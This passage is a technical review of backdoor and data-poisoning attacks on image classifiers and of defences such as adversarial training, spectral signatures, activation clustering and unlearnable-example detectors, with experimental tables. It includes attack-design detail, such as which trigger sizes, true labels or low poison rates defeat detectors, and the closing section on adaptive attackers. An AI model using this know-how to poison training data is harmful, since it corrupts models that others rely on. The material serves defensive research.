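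A backdoor that resists one kind of change may not resist another. D-ST, for example, assumes that poisoned images are more sensitive than clean ones to transformations such as rotation. A defender therefore has to choose a change that affects ordinary features more than the trigger.

### Later work without perturbation

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger stop using perturbations to find poison. Their new method, HARVEY, trains a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, then flags the images that this network fits. It works in five steps.

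1. Train an ordinary network for 20 epochs and select the half of the dataset with the lowest reverse cross-entropy loss, since poisoned images are usually easy to learn.
2. Train a new network on this half and make it unlearn the other half.
3. Use its losses to split the whole dataset again, and repeat the training with the most suspicious images. The split becomes stable after about ten rounds.
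4. Use the network from the first round to recover clean images of the target class that later networks wrongly flag.
5. Train the final network in the ordinary way on the images that are not flagged.

With the same type of network and poison rates as in the A-ABL experiments on CIFAR-10, HARVEY found 100% of the BadNets poison with a precision of 56%, almost the same as A-ABL. But it also found 100% of the Blend poison and 98.5% of the WaNet poison, with precisions of 70% and 67%. The final models had attack success rates below 2% and kept a clean accuracy of 93% to 94%. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

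These triggers can therefore be found without perturbation, and HARVEY is the better detector at this poison rate. Resistance to corruption is still used to screen inputs. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, compares a model's outputs across several corrupted copies of an image and tries to restore triggered images so they can still be used.

HARVEY's main experiments used a poison rate of 10%, or 5% for CLB on CIFAR-10. Its first step works best if the network learns poisoned images more easily than clean ones, which did not happen with BadNets at 1%. Resistance to perturbation may therefore be more useful for rare, conspicuous triggers than the comparison at 10% suggests.

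## Experiments in which adversarial training strengthens the backdoor

Some backdoors hardly work after ordinary training but work well after adversarial training. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) showed this with a simple clean-label attack. The attack adds a sticker to the bottom right corner of images from the target class and keeps their correct labels. The sticker is 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. Unlike CLB, the attack does not first make the images harder to recognise, because that step could have interfered with the adversarial training.

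The poison rate was 5% of all images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each class in those datasets is about a tenth of the data, so half of the target class carried the sticker. An ImageNet class is about 0.1% of the data, so the equivalent rate there, with half of the target class poisoned, is 0.05% of all images. The perturbation radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
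|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues also varied the radius, the number of attack steps, the distance measure and the network size, and adversarial training raised the attack success rate every time. On MNIST, the rate was still 38% at half the radius. Perturbing each image in a single step, which takes less compute, raised the rate from 64% to 84% on CIFAR-10.

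The effect is just as clear when less of the target class is poisoned. With the sticker on only 1% of CIFAR-10, which is a tenth of the target class, adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 15% to 89%. This result addresses an objection in one of the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), that an attacker could rarely poison half of a class. With a single-pixel trigger and a 5% poison rate, adversarial training raised the success rate from 31% to 70%.

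The backdoor can't survive mainly because projected gradient descent sometimes misses the worst version of an image. Weng and colleagues found that the backdoor also grew stronger under interval bound propagation, a training method that calculates guaranteed limits on how far any allowed perturbation can move the network's outputs. On MNIST, the attack success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 0.5%, it rose from 81.8% to 100%, although this training also cut clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

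Vulnerability to backdoors did not always rise with adversarial robustness, despite the word "trade-off" in the paper's title. Adding layers that filter noise out of the network's internal signals raised the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6% without making the network robust at all. On MNIST, the same layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under adversarial attack and a backdoor success rate of 20.8%.

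### Triggers as robust features

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features that a robust network can still use. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, so the network has to rely on features that survive perturbation, such as shapes. A sticker that appears only on one class also survives perturbation and predicts the label perfectly.

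For example, suppose that 100 faint features each have the value 0.1 in the target class and −0.1 in the other class. Their sum is 10 or −10, so an ordinary classifier can separate the classes easily and gains little from using a sticker. A perturbation with a radius of 0.2 can turn every 0.1 into −0.1 and vice versa, so the faint features no longer help. But if a sticker raises a pixel from 0 to 1, the pixel stays at 0.8 or more even after the worst perturbation. A robust classifier therefore gains much more from using the sticker.

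CLB perturbs correctly labelled pictures before training so that the network relies on the trigger. Adversarial training has much the same effect, but it perturbs the pictures during training.

The direct evidence for the explanation is thin. Weng and colleagues published saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction, for one ImageNet picture with and without the sticker. The robust network's maps followed the visible objects more closely than the ordinary network's did. A NeurIPS reviewer accepted that the effect was real but found a single example too weak to establish its cause.

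Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation, although Weng and colleagues describe its trigger as non-robust. The trigger set the blue channel to zero in a small region, a change that people barely notice. Adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Whether a feature survives adversarial training depends on its size relative to the radius, not on whether people notice it. Removing the blue from a bright pixel can change one value by up to 255/255, which a perturbation of 8/255 cannot undo.

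The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarised the reviewers' views, proposed a narrower claim than a general trade-off. It suggested that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class label. This fits the evidence better because it does not imply that adversarial training should strengthen backdoors with false labels. Adversarial training weakens those backdoors when the trigger is a faint overlay or a warping of the image.

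Weng and colleagues did not report the loss of individual images, but a correctly labelled picture with a trigger that the network has learned should be easy to classify, even under attack. A defender who flags the images with the highest robust loss would then miss nearly all the poison. Looking for unusually low losses, which is how A-ABL found the CLB poison, is more promising.

### Why two MNIST studies disagree

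Manoj and Blum found that adversarial training on MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3 blocked a backdoor that ordinary training had implanted. Weng and colleagues used the same dataset and radius, but found that adversarial training strengthened a backdoor that ordinary training had mostly failed to implant. The experiments differed in trigger size and in the labels.

Manoj and Blum's faint X stayed within the perturbation set, so a network that is robust at a clean digit gives the same answer when the attacker adds the X, whatever labels the attacker used. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the robust network classified 93.4% of digits correctly under attack, so a trigger that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 could have fooled it on only about 7%. A white sticker on MNIST's black background changes pixels by 1, which is more than twice the radius of the perturbation set.

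The results of ordinary training depended on whether the labels were true or false. With false labels, an ordinary network has to learn the trigger to fit the data. Manoj and Blum's attack succeeded on every test digit, so adversarial training could only lower its success rate. With true labels, the network could fit the data without the trigger, and the attack success rate was 17.2%, so it could still rise a lot.

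| Trigger | False labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Within the radius | Ordinary training learns it and adversarial training blocks it (Manoj and Blum) | It should fail wherever the network is robust |
| Far outside the radius | Both kinds of training learn it (Zhao and Wressnegger, with patches on CIFAR-10) | Ordinary training learns it weakly and adversarial training learns it well (Weng and colleagues) |

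Whether the backdoor can survive therefore depends on the size of the trigger, while the labels determine whether there is anything for adversarial training to strengthen. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* concludes from the MNIST trial that adversarial training can protect against backdoors as well as manipulated inputs, which applies to the top row of the table. Manoj and Blum trained for only two epochs, which may also have contributed to their result.

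### Radius and kind of perturbation

Gao and colleagues replied to Weng and colleagues with a broader set of experiments. They first repeated the clean-label test on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 checkerboard and a poison rate of 0.5%. The attack success rate rose with the radius and reached 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the attack success rate fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

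In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings "incomplete" because the earlier work ignored the effect of the radius. This is not quite fair, because the supplement to Weng and colleagues' paper includes a CIFAR-10 run at a radius of 16/255, where the attack success rate was still 100% and clean accuracy was 62.8%. The networks differed, but the most likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of poison. Weng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class and Gao and colleagues a twentieth, so a large radius may only stop patches that are rare in the training data.

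The geometry does not explain the collapse at 16/255. The checkerboard trigger changes some pixels by half their range or more, so it is still far outside the perturbation set. The collapse is also of limited practical use to a defender, because the network loses about a quarter of its accuracy at 16/255.

Spatial adversarial training, in which the search moves pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their values, worked much better. Against the checkerboard, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3.03% and left a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shifts distort the patch. For instance, moving a checkerboard of single pixels sideways by half a pixel mixes its black and white squares into grey, but a picture of a ship stays recognizable after the same shift.

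Searching for the worst shift also matters. Random shifts that lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, to 83.68%, left an attack success rate of 44.98%. Larger random shifts reduced the attack success rate to 9.89%, but they also lowered clean accuracy to 80.49%.

Spatial training reduced the attack success rate of the Blend overlay, which covers the whole image, only to about 80%. L∞ training at a radius of just 4/255 reduced it to 4.56%, with a clean accuracy of 87.17%. The WaNet attack failed under both kinds of training. In the journal version, L∞ training at a radius of 8/255 almost removed Blend backdoors with an opacity of up to 0.15 and greatly weakened one with an opacity of 0.2.

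A faint trigger that covers the whole image can be built to survive adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces Grond, a backdoor attack whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made three networks much more robust but did not lower Grond's success rate. However, Grond is a stronger threat than poisoned data alone, because the attacker also adjusts the network while planting the backdoor.

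### Composite adversarial training

Because a defender doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch or an overlay, Gao and colleagues combine the two kinds of perturbation in what they call composite adversarial training. In the journal version, the algorithm processes each batch of images as follows.

1. Search for the shift in pixel positions that most increases the loss, and apply it.
2. Search for the change in pixel values that most increases the loss of the shifted image, and apply that too.
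3. Update the network on the result, with the label from the dataset.

The 2022 version used an L∞ radius of 2/255 and kept the parameters of the spatial shift within 0.025 of their values for no shift. It was tested on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, with poison rates of 1% for patches and 5% for Blend and WaNet. The average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, with no attack above 5.48%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. The best of the four competing defences, neural attention distillation, had an average attack success rate of 7.77% and a clean accuracy of 88.20%, but it requires clean data.

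The results were weaker on CIFAR-100. The average attack success rate was 5.46%, one of the Blend attacks still succeeded on 22.88% of test images, and clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%. The journal version uses larger limits and mixes some random perturbation into the worst-case one, which recovers a little accuracy, but it does not fully remove a BadNets backdoor when the poison rate is 5% or 10%.

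Composite training gives the defender a safe model but doesn't identify the poisoned images. In principle, the defender could use the loss to find them, as on MNIST, but the network misclassified about 19% of clean test images after training on the checkerboard dataset. If it misclassified a similar share of clean training images and 1% of the training set were poisoned, flagging every misclassified image would produce a list in which only about 5% of the images were poisoned. It would also miss all the clean-label poisoned images.

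### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Weng and colleagues also tested whether two existing detectors of poisoned data still work when the network is robust. Both detectors search each class for images that activate the network in an unusual way. This approach suits dirty-label poison. In a poisoned traffic-sign dataset, for example, the network labels both ordinary speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but their activations differ because it relies on the number in the first case and the sticker in the second.

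*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for the direction in which a class's activations vary most. If a class contains two distinct groups, that direction tends to run from one group to the other.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For every image x in a class, record the activations R(x) in a late layer, and compute the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the differences R(x) − R̄ vary most, using singular value decomposition.
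4. Give each image the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues prove that the direction separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The poisoned share of the class, ε, must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ apart if only 1% is, so rare poison has to be much more distinctive for the guarantee to apply.

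In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 500 dirty-label images to a class of 5,000, each marked with a single pixel or a small shape. In each of the eight attacks they list at this rate, the removal step left at most seven poisoned images. The retrained networks misclassified triggered images about as often as a network trained on clean data.

Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*) uses the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, it compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits the images into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. In the original experiments, which used dirty labels, k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different group from the clean ones.

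The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer several. One rule compares the sizes of the groups, because a clean class tends to split roughly in half. Another measures how well two groups fit the data. A third trains a new network without the suspicious group and checks whether that network gives the removed images their dataset labels. If it mostly assigns them to another class, they are probably poisoned.

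Clean-label poison would defeat the third rule even if the clustering worked perfectly, because its labels are correct. For example, the new network would classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, which matches its label.

### Detection no better than chance

Weng and colleagues compared an ordinary network trained on stickered images with false labels to an adversarially trained network trained on stickered images with true labels. The table shows the precision, which is the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that were poisoned. The last two rows give the calculated precision of removing images at random from the target class.

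| Detector and poison | 5% poison rate | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, false labels, ordinary training | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures, true labels, adversarial training | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering, false labels, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering, true labels, adversarial training | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Random choice, false labels | 33% | 9% | 5% |
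| Random choice, true labels | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The random rows differ because the two attacks poison different fractions of the target class. At the 5% rate, the attack with true labels poisons 2,500 of the 5,000 images in the class, or half. The attack with false labels adds 2,500 images from other classes, so a third of the enlarged class is poisoned.

A detection rate of 50% here is exactly what a random choice would achieve. Both detectors were useless on the robust network at every poison rate, even though the experimental setup favored them. For spectral signatures, the experimenters assumed that the defender knew the target class, and for activation clustering, they always removed the group with more poison. The ImageNet results were similar, with precisions of 50.5% and 47.8% at the highest poison rate and 13.1% and 9.7% at the next highest.

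Removing images this way did not protect the model either. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate on the robust network was still above 97% after either detector had removed the images it flagged. On ImageNet, activation clustering reduced the rate from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it removed so many clean images that the new network recognised only 8% of the target class, compared with 38% before. An attack is less likely to succeed on a network that rarely predicts the target class at all.

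The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so either could explain why the detectors fail. Separating their effects would take two more runs, one with true labels and ordinary training and one with false labels and adversarial training.

Correct labels may make poisoned images harder to detect, because a clean-label image activates the same class features as its neighbours, plus the trigger. It therefore has less to set it apart than a stop sign among speed-limit signs. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the activations of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the images with the checkerboard formed a separate cluster, even though their labels were true, judging by the stated settings. This is only weak evidence that such images are easy to separate, because two-dimensional plotting can exaggerate gaps that a detector would not find. The cluster was gone after composite training,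 presumably because the network had not learned the trigger.

The highest poison rate is also a poor test because both detectors assume that less than half of a class is poisoned, and the clean-label attack poisoned exactly half. The results at 1% are more informative, since the attack poisoned only a tenth of the class and activation clustering had found the false labels perfectly at the same rate. At 0.5%, both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 even with false labels and an ordinary network, so adversarial training cannot explain that failure.

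*Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports more success with clustering. It describes planting backdoors in robust models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 96%, and then detecting the infected models by clustering their features. However, this method identifies backdoored models, not the images that caused the backdoor.

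### Recovering the trigger from the network

A backdoor that a robust network has learned well may be easier to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse, which is applied to trained models, searches for patterns that work as triggers, pastes them onto images with random labels and continues training until the network ignores them. It tends to fail on complex triggers in ordinary networks. When Weng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an elaborate watermark as the trigger, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network with false labels, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in a robust network with true labels. On ImageNet, the pattern reconstructed from a robust network visibly resembled the original trigger.

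The labels and the training again changed together, so the improvement may not come from robustness alone. Weng and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger only to repair the model, but a defender could also search the training images for it to help flag the poisoned ones.

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in ordinary backdoored networks. They perturbed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a network misclassify them, without aiming for any particular class. A clean network's errors were spread almost evenly over the classes, but a backdoored network assigned most of the perturbed images to the attacker's target class. These images also produced features much like those of triggered images. A defender could use the errors to learn which class to inspect.

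Niu and colleagues agree that adversarial training on poisoned data does not stop backdoors, but they use perturbed images to remove them. They start from a network that already has the backdoor and fine-tune it on perturbed images from a small extra dataset. The network responds to these images as if they contained the trigger, but their labels come from many classes, so fine-tuning breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. In contrast, training on the full poisoned dataset reinforces that link with every triggered image. The extra dataset may itself contain some poison, and the method alternates between repairing the network and using it to find and remove poisoned images from that dataset.

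## Experiments on poisoning without a trigger

An attacker does not need a trigger to make a model inaccurate in general or to make it fail on one chosen input. Many such attacks change correctly labelled images by amounts small enough to fit inside the perturbation set usually used in adversarial training. Adversarial training often protects a model against these attacks, but it is a poor way to find the altered images.

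### Delusive perturbations and unlearnable examples

An attacker could add one faint pattern to every image of a stop sign in a training set and a different one to every image of a speed-limit sign, leaving all the labels correct. A network trained on these images can tell the classes apart by the patterns, so it learns little about the signs themselves and fails on photographs without the patterns.

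*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) lists several names for this kind of data, including availability attacks, delusive attacks and unlearnable examples. The term "unlearnable examples" comes from a protective use, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*. People can alter their photographs before posting them, so that a company that collects them without permission trains a useless model.

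One common method, error-minimising noise, changes each image until a network's loss on it is very small, so the network has little left to learn from the picture. Another method moves each image towards a wrong class. According to *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a network trained on images changed in this second way fits them almost perfectly, but does as badly on the unaltered originals as on new images.

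If a developer holds back part of a poisoned dataset for validation, the validation accuracy will not reveal the poisoning. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained networks on five unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. The networks correctly classified more than 99.9% of held-out poisoned images but only 10% to 15% of clean ones, where random guessing would give 10%.

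### Why adversarial training restores accuracy

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D}).$$

The natural risk on the left is the average loss of a classifier f on the clean data D. The adversarial risk on the right is its robust loss on the altered data D̂. If the attacker moved each image by at most the training radius, the clean original lies in the perturbation set of the altered image. The original also has the same label, so the highest loss in that set is at least the loss on the original. Averaging over all images shows that the adversarial risk is at least the natural risk.

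The bound can fail at a smaller radius because the original may lie outside the set. A larger radius keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. In either case, the bound is useful only if training achieves a low robust loss.

The labels agree here, so the overlap doesn't create the conflict that exposes dirty-label poison. Adversarial training in effect puts the clean originals back into the training data, and no example stands out.

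Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 that each altered every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel. The table shows accuracy on clean test images. Adversarial training used the same 8/255 limit.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Noise from a trained generator network | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Each image moved towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
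| Each image moved towards its own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, towards its own class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training recovered nearly all the accuracy it reaches on clean data. Random noise of the same size gave accuracies of only 10.5% to 63.4%, so the search for the worst perturbation is essential.

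A simple model from the same paper explains the recovery. Each input has one strong feature, with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 10,000 weak features with means of 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses all the features and is right 92% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can reverse the weak features. The best classifier for the altered data then classifies only 50% of clean inputs correctly. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.02 ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than the radius, so it uses only the strong feature and classifies 84% of clean inputs correctly.

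The attacker can instead strengthen the weak features to 0.03, so that ordinary training relies on them too much and accuracy drops to 90%. Adversarial training in effect subtracts the radius from each mean, which brings the weak features back to 0.01 and the accuracy back to 92%.

### Attacks on adversarial training itself

Strengthening the weak features does little harm to clean accuracy, but it can ruin robustness. In the simple model, adversarial training on the strengthened data produces almost the same classifier as ordinary training, one that relies on the weak features. That classifier is right about 49% of the time under test-time perturbations of 0.02, compared with 84% for one that uses only the strong feature.

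Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) developed this into an attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* They use a slightly robust network to move each image towards its own class, and call the result a hypocritical perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with the attacker's limit and the training radius both at 8/255, accuracy under a strong set of test-time attacks fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the data was unusually good.

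Their remedy is to train with a larger radius. An altered image is at most ε from its original, and a test-time perturbation moves the original by at most another ε, so training at a radius of 2ε covers every perturbed version of the original. In practice, a radius of 14/255 was enough, giving 48.63% accuracy under attack and 80.00% on clean images. The defender has to find a suitable radius by slow trial and error, and the larger radius lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The poisoning attack requires control of most of the data. When a fifth of the images were altered, robustness was practically the same as with clean training data.

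*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes a cruder attack, with noise limited to 32/255, that reduced robust accuracy from about 50% to 30%. The attack worked only when the attacker used a robust network to make the noise, because adversarial training discards the faint features that an ordinary network relies on.

Other attacks reduce clean accuracy even when the radius covers the attacker's changes. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, introduced EntF, which entangles the features of different classes. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, compared EntF with older attacks and with their own, MI-UE, which makes a network's internal representations of images in the same class nearly identical. SEM is an earlier attack designed to remain effective under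 adversarial training. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training at different radii.

| Poison | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
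| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

The older attacks fail once the radius is close to the attacker's limit of 8/255, but MI-UE still lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points at that radius. This is compatible with the theorem, which does not guarantee that training reaches a low robust loss or that the network generalises to new images.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar figure for another new attack, 74.5% after adversarial training, which is 21.5 points lower than on the original data. The original-data figure seems to come from ordinary training, in which case part of the gap is the drop that adversarial training normally causes.

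Attackers can also make changes that fall outside the perturbation set. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that blur the images in each class with that class's own filter. The attacks don't limit how much the blur can change each pixel, and adversarial training does not restore accuracy.

### Training against generated poison

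*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen test image. The defender creates fresh poison in every batch and trains the network to withstand it, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the perturbation that most increases an image's own loss.

1. Split the batch at random, with about three quarters of the images in the first part.
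2. Treat the images in the second part as the attacker's targets, and choose as their false label the most common label in the first part.
3. Run a few steps of a known poisoning attack, which alters the first part so that training on it would push the targets towards the false label.
4. Update the network on both parts with their original labels.

The main attack in step 3, gradient matching, alters images so that training on them affects the weights much as training on the target with the false label would. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended network and in none against the defended network. The defense lowered the success rate of MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of the victim's training, from 69.5% to 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the standard errors are as large as ten percentage points.

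A defence trained only on gradient matching also worked against other attacks. When the victim retrained just the last layer of a network, the defence reduced the success rate of two feature-collision attacks from 100% to 0%.

Normal adversarial training also stops such attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy more. With a radius of 8/255, it held the success rate of one of the feature-collision attacks to 5%, with a clean accuracy of 77.8%. With training against poison of the same kind, the attack's success rate was 10% and clean accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 92.0% for an undefended network.

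Spectral signatures and activation clustering did better than either in this test, stopping the attack completely with an accuracy of 91% to 92%. However, the experimenters gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, and feature collision gathers the poison around the target, where a filter can find it. When the victim trained a whole network from scratch and the attacker used gradient matching, the filters protected the network much less than training on generated poison did.

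Geiping and colleagues protect the model without identifying any poisoned images, but their plots suggest a way to look for some. The defended network assigned poisoned images near the target to the target's true class rather than the class they were labeled with, so a defender could flag images whose labels differ from the network's predictions. Geiping and colleagues did not measure how well this would work. If the network misclassified 11% of clean training images, roughly its error rate on clean test images, and 1% of the data were poisoned, at most about 8% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

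### Detection without false labels or a clean majority

Delusive data violate two premises of the geometric argument, because they are correctly labelled and may not be in the minority. Images moved towards their own class should be easier to classify than clean ones, even under attack, so searching for high robust loss would tend to flag any remaining clean images. If the attacker altered every image, ranking by robust loss would only sort the poisoned images by difficulty. Tao et al. (2021) point out that a perfect filter would then remove all the training data.

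A defender can still check whether the dataset as a whole is poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao propose two tests that rely on the added patterns being easy to learn.

- Train a linear classifier or a network with two layers, and raise an alarm if it fits more than 70% of the training data. The two-layer network fitted 57% of clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% of each of six poisoned versions.
- Shift the brightness of every training image by half the pixel range, train a larger network on the result, and test it on held-out images without the shift. With a downward shift, accuracy was 49% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on the poisoned versions, because the shift destroys much of the picture but leaves the added pattern intact.

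At a poison rate of 60%, the brightness test detected all five kinds of poison tried, but at 40% it detected only some. Neither test wrongly flagged CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet at the 70% threshold, but three clean datasets are a small sample. A simple classifier also fits most of MNIST, so the first test would raise a false alarm there. The first test can also miss poison, since Zhu, Miao and colleagues note that a linear classifier fits one kind, autoregressive noise, no better than clean images. The brightness test still detects that kind, with accuracies of at least 91%.

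If only part of the dataset is poisoned, it becomes possible to flag individual poisoned images. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this using the fact that networks learn unlearnable examples faster than clean ones. The method trains a network briefly on half of the data and tests it on the other half. Images that the network gets wrong are probably clean, so the method moves them to a second set of classes, such as "clean stop sign" beside "stop sign". Repeating this teaches the network to separate clean images from poisoned ones. A later step retrieves poisoned images that were moved by mistake.

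Yu and colleagues define their error rates as shares of the clean and poisoned images, but the rates agree with their accuracy figures only if they are shares of the flagged and unflagged images. On that reading, the method found nearly all the CIFAR-10 images poisoned with error-minimising noise at a poison rate of 80%, with a precision of 98%. At 20%, precision was still 94%, but recall was only about 18%. With autoregressive noise at 20%, the flagged images were hardly more likely to be poisoned than a random selection.

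Low recall does limited damage when the poison rate is low, because a network can learn the real features from the clean images. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, undefended networks classified about 92% of clean test images correctly even when 60% of the training data was poisoned.

None of these detectors uses a robust model. Li, Wang and colleagues identify blurred images from unusually dark pixels along the edges, and the tests from 2025 and 2026 use adversarial training only to recover accuracy. A robust model could still help to diagnose a whole dataset if the defender has trusted test images. In the 2021 experiments by Tao and colleagues, ordinary training gave accuracy nine points higher than adversarial training on clean data, but 25 to 77 points lower on the altered versions. Higher accuracy from adversarial training would therefore suggest delusive poison rather than, say, a test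 set that is too hard. This check would miss EntF, because ordinary training still reaches 92% on it, compared with 76% for adversarial training.

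## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed with adversarial training in mind. An adaptive attacker knows the network, the training method and the defence, but still controls only part of the data. Geiping and colleagues point out that if a defender filters examples by how unusual they look on some measure, an attacker can make poison that looks normal on that measure. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the attacker has to give up to do it.

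### Which premises an attacker can break

Manoj and Blum show that adversarial training detects poison only under certain assumptions. The table lists four ways to violate them.

| Attacker's choice | Signal it weakens or removes | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger outside the perturbation set | High robust loss | The trigger is easier to see and often resists small perturbations |
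| True labels | High robust loss and visibly wrong labels | The backdoor is weaker after ordinary training, and only target-class images can carry it |
| Very few poisoned examples | A raised average loss, and the precision of any list of suspects | The attack success rate falls, especially for faint triggers |
| Poison that behaves like hard clean data | Resistance to perturbation, fast learning and separate clusters | The backdoor is weaker, or the attacker has to alter more images |

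A conspicuous patch lies far outside the usual L∞ perturbation set, and adversarial training at 8/255 does not stop it. The defender can add patches to the perturbation set, but has to guess what kind. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on images with patches of random noise. This lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 30% for a noisy checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% for a Firefox logo. An attacker who knew that the defender trained on noise would therefore choose the logo. Training with patches cut from other images worked better, lowering the success rate to about 26% for both triggers.

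An attacker can remove the conflict between a poisoned image and its clean neighbours by keeping the image's true label. This makes the attack much weaker after ordinary training. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues found that correctly labelled images with a patch gave an attack success rate below 20%. But Weng and colleagues showed that adversarial training can turn such a weak backdoor into a strong one, so keeping true labels may weaken the attack very little when the defender relies on plain L∞ training.

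If an attacker poisons very few examples, the defender's list fills with false alarms, but the attack is also weaker. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the success rate of Blend on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% with 150 poisoned images to 70% with 50. One detector still found 84% of those 50 images. Zhao and Wressnegger report that adversarial training suppresses even patch backdoors with false labels when few enough images are poisoned, so an attacker who poisons fewer images to avoid detection may lose the backdoor.

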